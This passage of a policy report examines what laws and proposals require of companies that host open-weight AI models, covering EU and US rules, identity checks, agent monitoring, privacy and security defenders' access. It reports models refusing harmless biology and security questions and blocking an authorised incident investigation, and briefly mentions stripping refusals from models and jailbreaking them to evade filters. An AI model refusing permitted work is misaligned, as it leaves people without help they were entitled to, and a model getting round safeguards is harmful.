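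The few available cases are less encouraging for careless users. The forum user who lost access to Gemini while running OpenClaw had tried a second way of logging in. Customers complained when Claude Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and security, and Gizmodo suggests that Abliteration is aiming at people annoyed by such refusals. Hugging Face, which was neither careless nor malicious, quickly found another model when the first one refused. People with an ordinary task seem willing to go elsewhere if they think the refusal is a mistake.

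As far as the reports show, none of these people received a warning that explained a real danger and offered a safer way to finish the job, and that is probably what matters most. "Request blocked" gives the employee at the accounting firm no reason to behave differently, and the obvious response is to try another model. A warning that the agent is about to delete 4,000 client files, with an offer to move them to a recoverable folder instead, might well work. But the employee had told the agent not to keep asking, so they might approve the deletion without reading the warning.

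A host or router could test whether explaining a refusal changes what careless customers do next. When its filter flags a session as careless, it could randomly show the customer either a bare error or an explanation with a safer option. It could then count how many in each group changed the agent's permissions, approved the action anyway or stopped using the service. A router would learn more than a host, because it could also see customers who switched to another host through the same account. If half of the customers gave up after a bare error and 60% after an explanation, the test would need about 400 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If OpenRouter had a way to recognise careless customers, it could probably find 800 quite quickly.

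## What do laws require of hosts, and what would stricter duties change?

A law could bind every host in a country at once, so a customer refused by one host would have fewer places to go. But as of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States has a law that clearly requires hosts to filter prompts, monitor agents' behavior or check who their ordinary customers are. Hosts have some legal duties, but most new AI laws apply to developers, and the latest American rule on cloud computing is mainly about China.

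### Provider, deployer or neither in the EU

The EU's AI Act mainly puts duties on providers and deployers. The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and first supplies it on the EU market under its own name. DeepSeek probably first supplied its R1 model there when it published the weights, so a host that later sells access to R1 doesn't become its provider.

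The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines support this reading. In one example, a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository is still the provider. That repository stores models, though, while a host also runs them.

A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. The accounting firm is a deployer because it decided what the agent was for. The host runs the model but has no say in the task. The Act's duties for distributors apply to those who distribute AI systems, which are more finished products than bare models. A host that only serves an unmodified model therefore probably falls outside all of these roles, though a court could disagree.

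A host's status changes if it does more than that:

| What the company does | Its likely status |
|---|---|
| Serves an unmodified open-weight model through an API | Neither provider nor deployer |
| Sells its own chatbot built on the model | Provider of an AI system |
| Uses the model to answer its own customers' complaints | Deployer |
| Retrains the model with more than a third of the computing used to train the original | Provider of the modified model |
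| Builds a product for the EU on a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU | Provider of the model as well as the product |

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, at roughly six per parameter per token, so the threshold would be a third of that, or about 6.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/33,000 of the threshold.

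Removing a model's refusals can take even less computing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says it sometimes takes only minutes. A company could therefore sell a model that refuses almost nothing and stay well below the threshold, despite changing the model's safety far more than most fine-tuning would. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so regulators could still treat the company as a provider.

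A host that became a provider would take on paperwork and, for some models, safety duties. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, providers of free, openly licensed models are exempt from some documentation duties but must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions do not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require corrections and fine providers.

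The EU's code of practice for these providers recognises that a developer can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling others about the risks. This is sensible for a developer that can't see how people use its model. But a host can see a good deal of that use, and the Act doesn't clearly make it responsible for monitoring.

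The Act's rules on high-risk systems could eventually affect some agents. OpenMined reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The guidelines don't settle how the companies behind those agents would divide the duties. An agent that organizes files on an office's shared drive probably wouldn't be high-risk.

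### The Digital Services Act

The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, sets duties for "hosting services", but it uses the term differently from this report. It means services that store information provided by a user, at that user's request. Hugging Face does this when someone uploads a model, and Together AI does it when a customer uploads a custom one. The definition fits a model's replies less well, because no user provided that text.

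*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes model-sharing sites as one of the hardest cases in platform governance, because a model can both contain content and work as an open-ended tool. Lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act mostly with content in mind.

If the Act did cover a host's model API, the host would need a way for people to report illegal content. Reporting works for public posts, which strangers can see, but it would do little about a fraudster's agent. The person who receives the agent's message doesn't know which host ran the model, and no outsider sees the rest of the conversation. The Act also requires a hosting service to tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but doesn't require it to look for such crimes.

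Companies covered by the Act don't lose their protection from liability merely because they voluntarily look for illegal content. This weakens one of the reasons Javadi and colleagues gave for companies to "play dumb". The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on the services it covers. A European country's requirement that hosts check every prompt could violate this ban, but a narrower duty might not.

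### Reporting and customer checks in the United States

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, a duty OpenRouter acknowledges in its terms. The duty covers companies that sell computer processing to the public over a network, which should include most hosts. The first time a company deliberately fails to report, it can be fined up to $850,000, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer than 100 million monthly users.

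The law doesn't require anyone to search for such material, so a host that deletes prompts unread may never learn of anything it has to report. A host that does make a report must keep the material for a year.

US sanctions law also prohibits American companies from serving certain people, organisations and countries. A host can be fined for serving them by mistake, so it has a reason to screen names and locations even without a general duty to verify identities.

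The US Commerce Department proposed such a duty for cloud companies in January 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require companies to verify foreign customers before opening an account. They would collect each customer's name, address, email, phone number and means of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. Foreign resellers would have to do the same with their customers. American customers would be exempt, but companies would have to make reasonable efforts to confirm that those customers were American.

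It isn't clear whether the proposal would cover hosts. It applies to services on which the customer can run software that is "not predefined". A firm that rents out GPUs fits this description. A customer who picks DeepSeek from Together AI's list can't install anything, so an ordinary model API may not be covered. Together AI's service for custom models is harder to classify, because the customer supplies the weights but perhaps not the software that runs them.

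The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) took comments on its proposed rule until April 29, 2024. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised it since. President Trump's administration revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule in January 2025, according to a presidential notice published by govinfo. The other order, from 2021, remained in place.

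### State laws on frontier AI

California's frontier-AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Running someone else's model isn't training it, so the law doesn't apply to a company merely because it is a host. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also regulates developers. Illinois's law doesn't cover Together AI either, unless it applies to companies that supply access to a model as well as those that train one.

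Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have duties under these laws for models they train themselves, but not for hosting DeepSeek's. California's law also addresses much larger accidents than a lost shared drive. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

### The chip rule of November 2026

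The new American rule that comes closest to regulating hosts is an export control. Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but many have been renting time on them in other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule, effective November 19, which requires a licence to send these chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power.

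National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 223 of the newer B300s. Chip sellers must find out what checks the data centre runs on its customers. If the data centre won't disclose them, BIS presumes the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

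Some hosts may still have to answer questions about their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies when someone uses the computing power to supply models to restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it can cover services sold through intermediaries. A host that rents chips in Malaysia and sells model access to firms in Shanghai could be such an intermediary.

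The threshold is high for a host, though. A server with eight B300 chips can hold Kimi K3, and a foreign data centre could run 27 of these servers for Chinese companies and stay below the threshold. The rule also depends on where the customer's company is based, so it doesn't cover a careless agent run by a company in Ohio.

Commerce went further in June 2026. In the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, it treated giving people access to a closed model as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this reading novel. If the same reading applied to open-weight models, an American host would be exporting a model every time a foreign customer used it. But US export rules generally exclude published software and technology, so Commerce would find that harder to argue for weights anyone can download.

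China's 2023 rules regulate the service instead of the developer. They apply to generative AI offered to the public there, including through an API, whether the model is open or closed. A company that finds a user breaking the law must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and tell the authorities. It wouldn't have to act against a careless user who breaks no law. Özcan and colleagues say the rules mostly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

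### Proposals to identify customers

Most proposals to give hosts more responsibility start with checking who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes such checks for companies that rent out computing power. The scheme would set a high threshold, meant to capture the development of the most advanced models, and adjust it over time. Above the threshold, companies would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim prefer this to controlling only chip sales, partly because a cloud company can suspend a customer's access at any time.

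An agent uses almost no computing power by these standards. A job of twelve requests, each with 8,000 tokens, takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations on a model with 32 billion parameters. A customer could repeat it 16 billion times before reaching 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law. The scheme would therefore identify a host that rented a huge number of GPUs, but not the host's customers or what their agents were doing.

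Andrew Yoon, director of research at the non-profit CivAI, has called for hosts to use classifiers and identity checks. MacCarthy describes a test in which Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and told it he wanted to start a pandemic, and the model answered. A host's classifier would probably catch such a blunt request, whether or not the answer was any good, and an identity check would help the police find the sender.

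Neither measure would help a host detect much careless delegation. An identity check would at least give the host a working phone number for the firm, so it could call if it noticed a problem some other way.

### Proposals to monitor agents

Hosts can also focus their monitoring on the customers most likely to cause harm. Hadley (2026), writing about terrorists' use of AI, argues that hosts should carry out proportionate checks on customers who make large-scale use of models stripped of their refusals. A host knows which model each customer runs, so it could identify these customers without reading their prompts.

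This would make a filter's flags much more reliable. The hypothetical filter described earlier checked 10 million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and fewer than one in a hundred of its flags were correct. Suppose that 100,000 of those sessions, including half of the harmful ones, used stripped models. If the host ran the filter only on these 100,000, it would flag 45 harmful sessions and about 100 others, so nearly a third of the flags would be correct. But the host would miss the 50 harmful sessions that used ordinary models, and fraudsters who learned about the rule would have a reason to jailbreak an ordinary model instead of using a stripped one.

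A targeted check would also miss most careless users, since few of them need a stripped model. To find them, a host would have to target what an agent can do. For example, it could run its extra checks only on sessions whose tool lists include deletions or payments. The tool list still wouldn't show whether the firm had a backup.

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and can include details such as the model it runs on or who is responsible for it. If the accounting firm's agent had one, the company that stores the firm's files could see that an agent was asking to delete them, and hold the deletion for a day. The identifier would be more useful if it also listed what the agent's owner had authorised.

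An activity log, which records what an agent received and did, would help only after the first deletion. If a host found the same kind of accident in many customers' logs, it could warn the makers of the agent program. To do this, the host would have to keep the logs, or at least a record of each accident.

A stricter law could require agent programs to ask a person before deleting many files. The host could hold back the tool request until the program confirmed that someone had agreed. This would protect the accounting firm better than any identity check. But lawmakers would have to regulate the programs as well as the hosts, and a program could send a false confirmation. Goemans and colleagues recommend rules on delegating to agents and on cloud services, but they admit that practical, legal and technical barriers could rule some of them out.

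### Privacy

Identity checks and logs create records that someone can later steal, misuse or demand. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, a cloud company would have to keep its foreign customers' details for at least two years after an account was closed or last used. One stated purpose is to make law enforcement requests easier. If a host also kept prompts, the records could link a named person to every question they had asked about an illness, a divorce or a government.

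The accounting firm's consent to such records wouldn't settle the matter, because its clients never signed the contract with the host. A government can also extend a duty to watch for crime to cover whatever it dislikes. Just Security points out that China already requires models to pass strict controls on political and other content before companies offer them to the public.

To limit the damage, the proposal would require companies to encrypt the records or protect them in other ways, and to keep them from employees who don't need them. These measures would protect the records only partly, at best, because some of the hosts in Dragos's study lost data through stolen credentials, and encryption doesn't stop a thief who has the right login.

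Keeping customers' identities separate from their prompts would be safer. A separate company could check a customer's passport and give the host only a code confirming that the customer is verified. The host would need the name only if it had grounds to suspect a serious crime. Filtering prompts and then deleting them is also much less intrusive than logging them. Privacy is therefore a strong objection to storing everyone's conversations, but a weaker one to blocking a few dangerous requests as they arrive.

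### Small hosts and foreign hosts

A new duty would cost small hosts a larger share of their revenue. Suppose filters, reviewers and legal advice cost a host $1 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a host that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $5 million. Some small hosts would close or sell to a bigger rival.

Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) raises the same worry about safety testing, which a rich laboratory can afford more easily than a small open-source team. Anthropic proposes exempting smaller developers, which is reasonable because a small developer probably can't train a very dangerous model. But a small host can serve the same model as a large one, and fraudsters would soon learn which hosts were exempt, so a similar exemption for hosts would be a poor rule.

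Lawmakers could instead make the duty depend on the model. A host might need stronger checks to serve a model that had performed well in tests of hacking or biology, but not to serve a small one that summarises emails. Small hosts could then avoid the stronger checks by not serving the models that require them. Governments could also pay for shared filters, since every host needs much the same ones.

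Strict rules could also push customers abroad, where American or European law has less force. Hadley warns that a company in a permissive country could offer a stripped frontier model to anyone with an account, which would spare users the cost of running it themselves. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban on open weights would stop legitimate users while "bad actors abroad would simply download them."

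MacCarthy replies that people need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or cloud companies to run them, and that US law can reach both. He compares such a ban to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect because weights, unlike guns, can be copied almost for free. But the largest models still need expensive servers, and in the displacement formula described earlier, a larger share of users give up when alternatives are harder to find. He proposes cooperating with other countries, especially China, to deal with hosts outside US jurisdiction.

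The US could also reach foreign hosts through chip sales. The November chip rule already requires sellers to ask overseas data centres about their customers, and a future rule could require them to ask about safeguards too. Mishcon de Reya considers chips easier to control than software because they are scarce and physically traceable. But an American rule about safeguards in a foreign company's data centre would need a clear legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that Congress has given BIS the power to impose even the current rule in full, since a bill to extend that power hasn't passed.

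A modest duty on hosts, such as having to show a warning, could help careless users even if criminals easily avoided it, because careless users are unlikely to move to a foreign host to avoid a rule.

### Defenders who need the model

The best-known argument against more filtering comes from the case described earlier. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse July's break-in, so its security team used GLM 5.2. OpenMined explains that the logs contained malicious commands and code for exploiting security flaws, which the closed models' safeguards are designed to detect.

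Hugging Face didn't know at the time whose model had attacked it. Five days passed before OpenAI identified the model as its own. A delay in the investigation could have been harmful, and the team couldn't have known how much time it had.

The case is weaker evidence against duties on hosts than it first appears. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure, so a law about hosts wouldn't have affected that step. The model's MIT licence also requires no registration, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. A law that made repositories withhold the weights would have been a much bigger obstacle.

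A small hospital under attack might have no servers that could run such a model, and would have to use a host. If the law required every host to block the same material that closed models block, the hospital would have nowhere to send its logs. Mishcon de Reya adds that companies' safeguards regularly block security testers who have written permission for their work.

Several authors would solve this by treating verified defenders differently. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes basing what a model may answer on who is asking, instead of refusing everyone or allowing everything. OpenMined, which develops such technology, suggests that Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was investigating. Mishcon de Reya also favours levels of access with accountability.

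However, verification has to happen before an emergency, because a security team that applies for access on the night of a break-in may wait days for an answer. Large companies would probably register in advance, but many small ones wouldn't know they needed to. A host could reduce the problem by giving established customers temporary access and reviewing each case afterwards, though a criminal with a stolen account might also request that access.

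Verified access doesn't address careless delegation. An authorised security team can still give an agent a login that deletes the evidence.

### What the open-weights dispute means for hosts

The debate over open weights in the summer of 2026 was mostly about models, but new restrictions could also have greatly affected hosts. American officials accused Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3, which Moonshot denied, and considered restricting Chinese models. One proposal was to declare a national emergency and limit commercial dealings with those models. Depending on its wording, the declaration might have forced American hosts to stop serving DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, whatever their licences allowed.

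That would have removed much of what routers and hosts sell. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026. Customers could still have run the models themselves, with no host to notice misuse. Such an order could also have closed off access through approved American vendors, which is how Airbnb said it reached Chinese models when a congressional inquiry looked into its use of them, according to Straight Arrow News.

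In July, technology companies published an open letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. CBS News counted more than 70 signatories and Just Security counted 179. The difference probably reflects those who signed later. The signatories included Microsoft and eventually Google and Amazon, which all sell access to such models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. The signatories accepted "proportionate safeguards", a phrase that could cover anything from a warning label to an identity check.

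Anthropic didn't sign, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models, and safety tests for powerful models, open or closed. Anthropic competes with open-weight models, so it would gain from rules that slowed them down. None of these measures would directly require a host to monitor a customer.

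Mandatory tests could still affect hosts. Just Security suggests requiring models to pass safety tests before companies can offer them in the United States, and letting regulators withdraw any that later fail. A host could easily comply with a withdrawal order by removing the model. MacCarthy reports that the government's voluntary review of new models currently appears to exclude open-weight ones. A test before release also couldn't check which folders an employee would later let the model delete.
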